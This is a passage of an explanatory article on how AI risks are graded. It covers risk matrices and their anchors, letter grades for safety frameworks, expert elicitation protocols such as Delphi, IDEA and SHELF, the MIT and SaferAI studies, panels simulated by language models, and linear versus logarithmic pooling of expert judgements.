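Weak consistency also rules out red in the lowest row, because a red cell there would include one-in-a-billion risks that are smaller than some green ones. This is a problem for AI because a 0.9% chance of a $100 billion loss could not be graded worse than yellow, even though its expected loss is $900 million. Designers can reduce the problem by adding rows for rarer events, so that the lowest row contains only risks negligible at any plausible severity.

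A matrix ranks two risks correctly when one is in a higher band for both likelihood and severity, provided the colours never become milder towards the top right. Matrices therefore work best when the more severe harms are also the more likely ones. They also work for sorting risks into two groups if the smallest red risk is larger than the largest green one. These tests all use expected loss as the measure of risk. An institution that fears one huge disaster more than many small accidents may colour rare catastrophes more severely, but it should say so and not present the colours as a ranking by expected loss.

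Defenders of matrices mostly point to how people use them in meetings. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that they keep workshops focused, direct attention to the highest priorities and prompt discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper defines them poorly and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would help raters agree on the right cell, but they wouldn't correct the errors in the example above, where the bands are exact and everyone knows the figures. Unlike Talbot, the information company Wolters Kluwer sees little value in discussing the ratings, and recommends that people stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and spend the time working out how accidents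 could happen and whether the controls against them are reliable.

The evidence on how well risk matrices work is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices were not always better than text at presenting risks. When each band was a multiple of the one before, participants understood a matrix better if its labels increased in the same way. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reported on a review of oil-industry papers, most of which coloured their matrices inconsistently, for example by making some cells red that were less risky than yellow ones. Such mistakes can be avoided, but any matrix will still lose detail within each cell.

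The MIT survey did not need a matrix, because its experts spread their probabilities over the levels of severity. Their answers record the chance of several outcomes, whereas a matrix usually records only one. Averaging the levels would lose this detail, as averaging grades of likelihood does. For example, two experts can have the same mean severity of 3 when one is sure of a level 3 harm and expects a financial loss of at most $100 million, while the other is split evenly between levels 1 and 5 and expects a loss of at least $50 billion.

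### The number of grades and the cut-points

The MIT researchers chose five levels to keep the descriptions concrete enough for experts to apply consistently, without making the task too demanding. Fewer levels would have lost more detail, and with many more, the differences between neighbouring levels might have been too small for any evidence to show. The number of levels can also affect the probabilities experts give.

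According to JPT, there is no scientific method for choosing the cut-points of a matrix, and many practitioners use the ranges in their company's guidelines. A cut-point is easiest to justify where a decision changes, such as the loss at which a company could no longer pay its debts.

MIT's financial cut-points were initially $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, each 100 times the one before. Six experts then completed the survey while thinking aloud. They thought $10 billion was too low for a catastrophe, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the catastrophe threshold to $100 billion, which was also closer to the usual definition in research on global catastrophes, but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion.

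That change created the gap between the two levels. A harm that costs $10 billion a year adds up to $50 billion over the survey's five years, so the gap affects the very risks that prompted the change. A rater who expects a $50 billion loss has several ways to choose a level, and they give different answers:

- By difference, the loss is closer to "severe". It is $40 billion above the top of that level and $50 billion below the start of "catastrophic".
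- By ratio, it is closer to "catastrophic". It is five times the top of "severe" but half the threshold for "catastrophic".
- By the written descriptions, it is probably "severe", because the catastrophic level begins with "economic collapse", which a loss of $50 billion would not cause in a large country.

The rater could also split the probability between the two levels, but that would record doubt about the size of the loss when the rater has none.

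The choice can change a headline result. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance of a loss above $100 billion and a separate 10% chance of a loss of about $50 billion. The expert's probability of catastrophe is 5% if the smaller loss counts as "severe", 15% if it counts as "catastrophic" and 10% if the expert splits it evenly. The study uses 10% as its reference level when it compares risks, and the researchers warn that small changes in the anchors could move a risk above or below that level. They decided against a sixth level because they thought it would add too little precision to justify the extra work for raters. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level, but it would have made the "severe" band wider.

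### Anchors for different kinds of harm

A scale that covers many kinds of harm has to treat some very different events as equally grave. On the MIT scale, a breach of two million people's private data and an accident that kills 500,000 people are both "severe". The same event can also reach different levels in different areas. If the data breach costs $5 million and injures nobody, it is "severe" for privacy, "substantial" for financial loss and "negligible" for physical harm. If experts use the highest level, the area with the lowest thresholds will determine many of the grades. The researchers concede that experts may have concentrated on one area, such as financial loss, because it is easy to quantify.

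The thresholds also imply a dollar value per death. "Severe" begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. "Catastrophic" begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Under the threshold used before the pilot, the "catastrophic" figure would have been $10,000 per death, so the change made these two areas more consistent, though it also opened the gap.

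Other researchers use a very different rate. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which comes to $10 million per death. They call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. An accident that killed 50,000 people would be catastrophic by their definition and "severe" by MIT's, so comparing the two probabilities of "catastrophe" requires checking the anchors first.

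The MIT survey had no anchor for possible harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers told experts to adapt the human rights descriptions. The experts found this difficult, and some said that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of how important the risk was. The researchers left these ratings out of the main figures and warned readers not to interpret the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They suggest a separate study in which experts would first agree on a severity scale. Likelihood needs anchors as well, and the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues provides tables with concrete reference points for both severity and likelihood.

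### Letter grades for safety frameworks

Anchors are even harder to write when the scale measures the quality of a policy. Alaga and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose grading companies' safety frameworks from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") on seven criteria:

- Credibility: would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
- Robustness: does it allow for uncertainty and for measures that fail?
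- Feasibility: can the company meet its commitments?
- Compliance: is the company likely to keep them?
- Empowerment: do the responsible staff have the resources and independence they need?
- Transparency: can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- External scrutiny: do third parties review the framework and how the company applies it?

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more specific. The indicators for robustness, for example, are safety margins, redundancy, stress tests and regular revision. The grades have only general descriptions, which are the same for all seven criteria. A framework earns a B if it "mostly" satisfies a criterion and has only minor room for improvement, a C if it satisfies the core aspects but has "notable" room for improvement, and a D if it partially satisfies the criterion and needs "major" improvement.

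Suppose a company promises a yearly audit by an outside firm but no independent review of whether its framework would work. Audits and reviews are both indicators of external scrutiny. One rater may consider the missing review a notable weakness and give a C, while another considers it major and gives a D. They agree on the facts, but the rubric has no example showing which grade fits. Under an anchored version, frameworks with only one of the two might get a C, and those with both a B. That would make the grades more consistent, but it would also reward companies for having an audit, however poor.

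The descriptions also require raters to judge whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes. A rater who thinks AI might kill everyone will demand more effort than one who has in mind a $100 billion loss. A low grade may therefore reflect the rater's fear of AI as much as the quality of the framework.

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are hard to measure objectively and probably incomplete, that raters need scarce expertise, and that the grades may be difficult to tell apart, particularly the middle ones. The rubric shows companies what to improve but not how.

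The last limitation they list is that the criteria have no weights. If A counts as 5 and F as 0, a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else averages about 3.6, which rounds to a B, though it may do nothing to keep people safe. The researchers therefore advise against a single overall grade. For anyone who wants one anyway, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight, so that a zero for effectiveness makes the overall score zero. But the weights don't affect how frameworks rank, since doubling any of them doubles every framework's overall score. To give effectiveness more influence, the formula would have to raise the effectiveness score to a power.

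Alaga and colleagues proposed their rubric without applying it to real frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI object that a criterion such as "robustness" does not specify which practices would satisfy it. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 narrower criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%. Readers can check these scores more easily than a letter grade for "credibility". However, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they still relied on subjective judgement and assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

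The companies' own scales have similar problems. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

### With or without mitigations

A panel can grade a risk assuming no safeguards, the present ones or better ones. The MIT survey asked for two sets of forecasts, one for "business as usual" and one for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. For dangerous capabilities, the mean forecast probability of catastrophe was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% under pragmatic mitigations.

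The researchers kept the description of these efforts short because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would influence experts without meaning much to them, and that a detailed policy would build in assumptions many would reject. In the pilot, experts understood the phrase to mean realistic measures in the near term. Even so, the researchers accept that experts may have imagined different policies. An expert thinking of voluntary testing and another thinking of a strict licensing law could give different answers even if they agreed about the danger and how well each policy would work.

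This reason for brevity is weaker when a panel grades a particular AI system, because the organisers can list its safeguards. They can then ask for one grade with those safeguards working and another with them absent, so that readers can see how much a "low" grade depends on the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues similarly recommend that companies' frameworks pair each measurable threshold for risk with one for its controls. For instance, if a model can carry out a certain share of test attacks, its filters must block a certain share of dangerous requests. If the company can't meet the second threshold, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

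## How are experts' judgements elicited?

Even with a well-defined scale, a panel can produce an unreliable grade if its organisers ask for judgements in the wrong way. If the experts give their grades in turn at a meeting, for example, the first or most senior speaker may decide the result. Elicitation protocols are standard procedures for avoiding this and other biases.

### One elicitation, step by step

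Suppose a regulator wants a panel to grade an AI system on the invented five-grade scale, where the harm is a cyberattack that cuts off power to 100,000 people.

The organisers first choose the experts. Nobody knows every part of this problem, so they look for grid engineers, malware analysts and people who test AI models. They also want people who disagree about AI, because a panel of volunteers from a campaign against AI, or of the developer's former staff, would bias the grade. It helps to record who declined, since the people who accept may be the most worried.

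Next, the organisers send everyone the same evidence file, with the definition of the harm, the system's test results, its safeguards and the record of past attacks on power grids. Without the file, each expert would rely on whatever came to mind most easily, such as an attack in last week's news (availability bias). A one-sided file would push the whole panel in the same direction, so the experts should be able to add evidence to it.

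Each expert then grades the system privately and writes down the reasons. Privacy prevents experts from anchoring on each other's grades, which means starting from a grade they have heard and adjusting it too little. Writing down reasons makes it harder to give a confident but unsupported grade, especially if experts are also asked for the best argument against the grade they chose.

Suppose six of eight experts choose grade 2, one chooses grade 3 and one chooses grade 5. The organisers send the panel these grades and the reasons for them without names, so that an argument's influence doesn't depend on its author's status. A facilitator then opens a discussion by asking for the case for the highest and lowest grades before anyone defends the middle. The expert who chose grade 5 explains that they were counting any attack in which a criminal used the system to correct the grammar of an email,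 and the panel clears up the misunderstanding. The expert who chose grade 3 tells the others about a weakness in the grid's software that the file left out.

After the discussion, the experts rate the system again in private, because in front of colleagues they might give in to the majority or refuse to back down. Five now choose grade 2 and three choose grade 3. The organisers keep both sets of ratings, the reasons and the changes. They report the minority's view with the result, because "grade 2" alone would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

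### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Three widely used protocols arrange these steps differently. In Delphi, developed at the American think tank RAND in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually without open discussion. IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a workshop in which a trained facilitator helps the experts agree on one probability distribution.

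| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts give | Whatever the questionnaire requires, such as a rating or a probability | A lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a level of confidence | Enough points to draw a distribution, such as limits, a median and quartiles |
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written feedback | Feedback, then a facilitated discussion | Facilitated discussion in a workshop |
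| Number of rounds | Two or more | Two | One private round, then a group judgement |
| Does it seek consensus? | Traditionally yes, though many studies now only measure it | No | Yes, on a distribution |
| Final result | A summary of the last round | A mathematical combination of the second estimates | The distribution the group agrees on |

IDEA's four-step question is designed to reduce overconfidence. Suppose the quantity is the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals in a country next year. The expert first gives the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally the probability that the range contains the true number. People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, so the expert gives the extremes first, which makes them consider very different outcomes.

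The fourth step is needed because experts mean different things by "plausible". One may give a range of 20 to 50 attacks with a best guess of 30 and be only 60% confident in it. To compare this with other experts' ranges, the organisers can stretch it to a common level of confidence, such as 90%, by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60:

lower end = 30 − (30 − 20) × 90/60 = 15

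upper end = 30 + (50 − 30) × 90/60 = 60

This adjustment is a rule of thumb, since an expert's uncertainty may not widen in proportion. For questions about the probability of a single event, organisers usually skip the fourth step and ask only for lowest, highest and best estimates.

In SHELF, the group imagines a rational, impartial observer who has heard the whole discussion, and agrees on the distribution that this observer would hold. Agreement is easier because the experts don't have to give up their own opinions. But a forceful expert can sway the agreed distribution, which private second ratings would prevent, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator. Experts can also place chips in bins to show how likely they think each range of values is. The same method works for risk grades, with one bin for each grade.

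Organisers using the IDEA protocol treat disagreement among experts as information. The experts discuss their judgements to resolve ambiguous language, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, and the organisers then combine whatever estimates remain. This suits risk grades well, because a regulator may need to know that a quarter of the panel expects a catastrophe.

There is fairly good evidence that structure helps. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. In twelve studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the combined answers of people working alone; they were less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, so having a structure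 may matter more than which one the organisers choose. However, many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers, and they can't show how much a protocol improves judgements of harms that have never happened.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts. The researchers recruited experts from their own database, through nominations by participants, through a public self-nomination form, and through professional networks. They could track the response rate for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 invitees (20%) completed the survey. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The panel came from 37 countries and, according to MIT, included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.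 About 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies developing the most advanced AI.

The experts gave detailed ratings only for areas in which they considered themselves knowledgeable, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over the five levels of severity, once for business as usual and once for pragmatic mitigations. One expert on discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe" under business as usual, arguing that biased systems for hiring, credit and healthcare were spreading without adequate safeguards. With mitigations, the same expert put 60 points on "substantial" and 20 on "severe", because companies might apply the measures unevenly or get round them. A single grade would have been "substantial" in both cases and would not have shown this change.

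The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. In the later rounds, the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers, which they could revise after seeing histograms of the panel's answers and other experts' anonymous reasons. For the severity forecasts, the supplement describes this feedback only for the third round. Its example, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, has an AI-generated summary of the comments followed by the twelve comments in full. The summary saves time, but an inaccurate one could mislead the whole panel, so it's useful that the experts could check it against the originals. Filling in earlier answers also saves time but makes it easier to leave them unchanged.

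Some experts used the feedback to argue with their colleagues. One complained that the others were overlooking how often users deliberately prompt an AI system to produce toxic content. Another was surprised that so few saw a danger to the arts and recreation sector, and cited a report about erotic chatbots. Experts can exchange such arguments through Delphi without meeting, but replies take weeks.

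These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last two columns give the mean probability of a catastrophe by September 2030.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
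| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. It has the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities but a lower probability of catastrophe, so its raters must have put more weight on the levels just below catastrophe. The order of the five risks is uncertain because their mean severities are almost equal and their intervals for the probability of catastrophe all overlap.

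The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new panel at random from the actual raters, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the mean. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. It shows how much the result might change with other experts of the same kind, but it doesn't account for errors those experts share. If specialists in AI risk generally overestimate catastrophes, recruiting a thousand more would narrow the interval without correcting the overestimate.

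Pragmatic mitigations reduced the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Only five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and three of the risks in the table. The probability fell most for risks where it was high to begin with. The experts may believe that these risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun, but a high probability also has further to fall. The researchers say their design can't distinguish these explanations.

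The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the most responsible. For these ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median, plus a minimum share exactly on it. The paper's methods section gives that minimum share as more than 60%, but its supplement gives it as more than 50%, so anyone reusing the rule would need to check which applies. The researchers set no such rule for severity, because the experts rated it with probability distributions, and a threshold for single ratings doesn't suit those.

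All the experts, whatever their speciality, also picked up to three risks that worried them most, which produced a different ranking from the one by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about salient risks outside their field, or care about something the severity scale doesn't measure. An institution setting priorities should therefore decide beforehand which question it needs answered.

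The researchers give several reasons for caution about the panel's high probabilities. They chose specialists in AI risk for their technical knowledge, not for a record of accurate forecasts. Research on long-range forecasting has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and those who rate only their own speciality may be more worried still. The panel was also 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America.

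The researchers add that the results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a loose standard that 20% and 2% would meet. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the panel's figures.

### SaferAI's pilot and its cyber models

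Whereas the MIT experts had to judge broad kinds of harm, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, breaks an attack into steps and asks experts about each one. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) piloted this on a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group has got into a large company's systems with a fraudulent email and has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers asked experts how far that chance would rise if the group had help from a large language model (LLM).

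The experts based their answers on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the LLM could solve and estimated the group's chance of success.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol but lasted only two hours. Each puzzle took 15 minutes: seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for a second estimate. The researchers split the experts into two groups because people in groups of more than five often don't get to contribute fully. They also separated people from the same organisation. Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers later excluded two of those seven for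 misunderstanding the questions.

On average, the experts thought that the LLMs of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought an LLM that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. That range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable LLM would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier and less self-contained than Cybench puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use an LLM well.

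The published estimates show what the discussions changed. Here are those for the easiest puzzle and the fourth, by which time two of the seven experts in the table had stopped answering:

| Puzzle (fastest human time) | Group | First estimates | Second estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | A | 30%, 28%, 35%, 27% | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% |
| | B | 25%, 75%, 25.5% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
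| Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes) | A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| | B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

On the first puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%, while nobody else moved by more than seven points. Such a large change suggests the expert had misunderstood something, and discussion is good at correcting that kind of error. On the fourth puzzle, the experts within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from about 18 points to 25. With only five people, this could be chance, and the gap shrank slightly on the second and third puzzles. Still, it shows why agreement within one discussion group is weak evidence. If the researchers had run only Group B, they would have reported a small effect with hardly any disagreement.

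Murray and colleagues also found problems with the questions. The experts wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the LLM could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. A random order would reduce that pressure but make it harder for experts to keep their own answers consistent.

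SaferAI then applied the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which calculates risk from how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range for every quantity. A computer then draws values at random from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total damage.

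Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for different attackers, targets and methods in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts provided estimates for one of them, the model of a ransomware attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates per round, or 150 numbers counting both ends of each range. The experts left the space for reasons blank in 13% of cases.

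The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more when the assumed AI was more capable. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and publish them so that critics can say which number they think is wrong. A "high" grade is harder to criticise this way, because it doesn't show whether the panel expected more attackers or more damage.

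### Recalibrating the assessors

People who make dozens of estimates in a row learn how to use the scale as they go, so their first answers may not be consistent with their last. The adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment by Wisakanto and colleagues includes a recalibration step, in which assessors go back over their estimates, compare them with each other and with the scale's reference points, and correct any that are inconsistent. For example, if an assessor has graded a password-stealing tool as more likely to cause serious harm than a tool that can steal passwords and do more, at least one of those grades must be wrong.

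Small inconsistencies matter because assessors multiply their estimates. As Murray and colleagues explain, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest calculating the likelihood of a harmful scenario from three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Suppose the right values are 40%, 10% and 10%. Their product is 0.4%, which is grade 2 on the invented scale. An assessor whose estimates are each twice the right value gets 80% × 20% × 20% = 3.2%, which is eight times as high and belongs in grade 3. None of the three errors looks serious by itself, but comparing the product with a reference case, such as a type of attack whose frequency is known, could reveal the problem.

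Recalibration of this kind only makes estimates more consistent with each other, and they may still all be too high. Assessors may also adjust their estimates towards the total they expected. A reviewer can check for this if the original estimates are kept, along with a reason for each change.

### Panels simulated by language models

According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. If all nine of SaferAI's risk models were as large as its ransomware model, each expert would need to make about 450 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues therefore also had LLMs play the experts, and asked one human expert to review the LLMs' estimates of how much AI increases each quantity.

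Lorenz and Fritz studied such panels in more detail. They gave one LLM five roles: network defence specialist, malware analyst, AI security researcher, threat intelligence analyst and compliance officer. Each simulated expert received the same evidence and gave an estimate with reasons. The LLM, acting as mediator, then summarised the answers anonymously, and the simulated experts revised their estimates. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025.

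Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether the panels could predict known results. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks, including Cybench, that record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it, in a single round, from the other results. For the two main models, the correlation between estimates and actual results was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' results.

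The panels did well mostly because they were told which agents they were judging. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on Cybench was −0.22. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the LLMs for the Cybench scores directly, without the other results, the errors were about three to four times as large, which suggests that the LLMs had not simply memorised the published scores. The panels seem to have combined general knowledge of the agents with the scores they were given, much as a human expert would.

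The simulated experts were less good at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. The five roles also added less variety than five people would. On the ransomware questions, simulated experts running on the same LLM differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback, while the same role on different LLMs still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Close agreement among five roles on one LLM is therefore not a sign that the answer is certain.

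Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with human ones. On the questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. For the ransomware attack, the simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but not on quantities. These are the median second-round estimates at the highest level of AI capability:

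| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year from the humans' estimates, about 8,400 from GPT-5.1's and 157,500 from Claude Opus 4.1's. The reasons the two LLMs gave don't explain the difference. Both cited the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave different estimates of how many attackers those limits would allow.

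In SaferAI's own comparison, Murray and colleagues also found that simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human experts'. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities often implied a much smaller effect of AI, and their total risk estimate was lower and less uncertain. Claude Opus 4.1 erred in the opposite direction in Lorenz and Fritz's test, so users can't correct simulated panels by adding a fixed amount.

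A third comparison repeated a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the median estimate was about 65 millimetres for both LLMs and 120 for the experts. Nobody will know for decades which estimate was closer.

Agreement with human experts can't show that a simulated panel of LLMs is calibrated, because nobody has shown that the experts are calibrated. LLMs learn from texts that experts write, so they may well share the experts' mistakes. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot were also 16.6 points apart, so no simulated panel could have matched both. Lorenz and Fritz accept that agreement can't show calibration and treat it only as supporting evidence.

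Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark test does measure calibration, and the results were good. When they sorted the estimates into bins and compared them with the actual success rates, the two main models were off by an average of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But predicting one AI agent's score from the scores of twenty similar agents is much easier than predicting what criminals will do with a new system, so the doubt about seed questions applies here too.

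Simulated panels may be more useful for testing a questionnaire. Experts in the ransomware study were told that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. They then had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The humans started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000 and reflects a reasonable reading of the question. The fifth expert in the Claude panel started from $575,000 and cut it to $275,000 after feedback showed that it was unusually high. The fifth in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its higher figure and explained that the others were probably mixing two quantities.

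The feedback had moved one simulated expert away from the intended reading because the majority had chosen the other one. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they wanted the average among victims who pay, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Running the full set of ransomware questions with GPT-5.1 took about eleven minutes and cost $10.94, so it is practical for organisers to check for such ambiguities before they ask nine specialists for 50 estimates each.

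## How are several experts' judgements combined into one grade?

Suppose five experts grade an AI system on the invented five-grade scale and choose 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5. The most common grade (the mode) is 2, and so is the middle grade (the median). The mean is 3.2, which rounds to 3, and the maximum is 5. A regulator could publish a 2, a 3 or a 5 from the same grades, so it should choose its rule for combining them before it sees them.

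### Combining single grades

The median and the mode don't depend on how far the dissenters are from the majority. Both would still be 2 if the two worried experts had chosen grade 3. The maximum depends only on the highest grade, and it tends to rise with the size of the panel. If each expert has a 5% chance of choosing grade 5 by mistake, at least one will do so in 23% of panels of five and 64% of panels of twenty.

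The mean uses every answer, but it treats the grade numbers as measurements, when only their order matters. If one system gets grades of 1, 1 and 5 and another gets 2, 2 and 2, their means are 2.33 and 2. The scale's designers could equally have numbered the five grades 1, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5. The first system's mean would still be 2.33, but the second's would be 3, so which system ranks higher depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The median doesn't have this problem, because the first system's median is the lowest grade and the second's is the next one up, however the grades are numbered. With an even number of experts, the median may fall between two grades, and the organisers can then publish both.

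Averaging the probabilities behind the grades avoids arbitrary numbers, but the bands are often too wide for this to work well. The midpoints of grades 2 and 5 are 0.55% and 60%, so the grades 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5 average to about 24%, which is grade 5. If the two experts who gave a 5 had 25% in mind, the average would be about 10%, which is grade 4. Organisers who want an average should therefore ask for probabilities from the start.

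### Pooling grade distributions

If each expert gives a grade distribution, the organisers can combine all of them into one. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities for each grade:

P(k) = w₁p₁(k) + w₂p₂(k) + … + wₙpₙ(k)

Here pⱼ(k) is the probability that expert j puts on grade k, and the weights w add up to 1. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, each raised to the power of its expert's weight, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

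P(k) ∝ p₁(k)^w₁ × p₂(k)^w₂ × … × pₙ(k)^wₙ

The two pools treat a dissenter very differently. Suppose four experts agree on one distribution, a fifth fears the top grade, and all five have equal weight:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 30% | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| The dissenter | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
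| Logarithmic pool | 26.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% | 6.9% | 2.7% |

A fifth of the dissenter's 50% remains in the linear pool, but almost none of it remains in the logarithmic pool. An expert who is sure that the top grade is impossible has even more influence on a logarithmic pool. If one of the four lowered their probability for grade 5 from 1% to 0.001% and moved the difference to grade 2, the logarithmic pool's figure would fall from 2.7% to 0.7%, while the linear pool's would barely change. An answer of exactly 0% would reduce the logarithmic pool's figure to zero, whatever the other experts answered. Organisers can forbid zeros, but the result then depends on the smallest number they allow.

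The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that geometric averaging, which the logarithmic pool uses, is justified when the experts' beliefs rest on the same information. They think linear pooling can be defended only as a fair procedure, not as a way to reach the truth. But a linear pool makes sense to someone who thinks that one of the five experts understands the system correctly and doesn't know which. For rare catastrophes, that is often a more accurate description than five experts interpreting the same evidence with small errors, which is a good reason to prefer the linear pool there.

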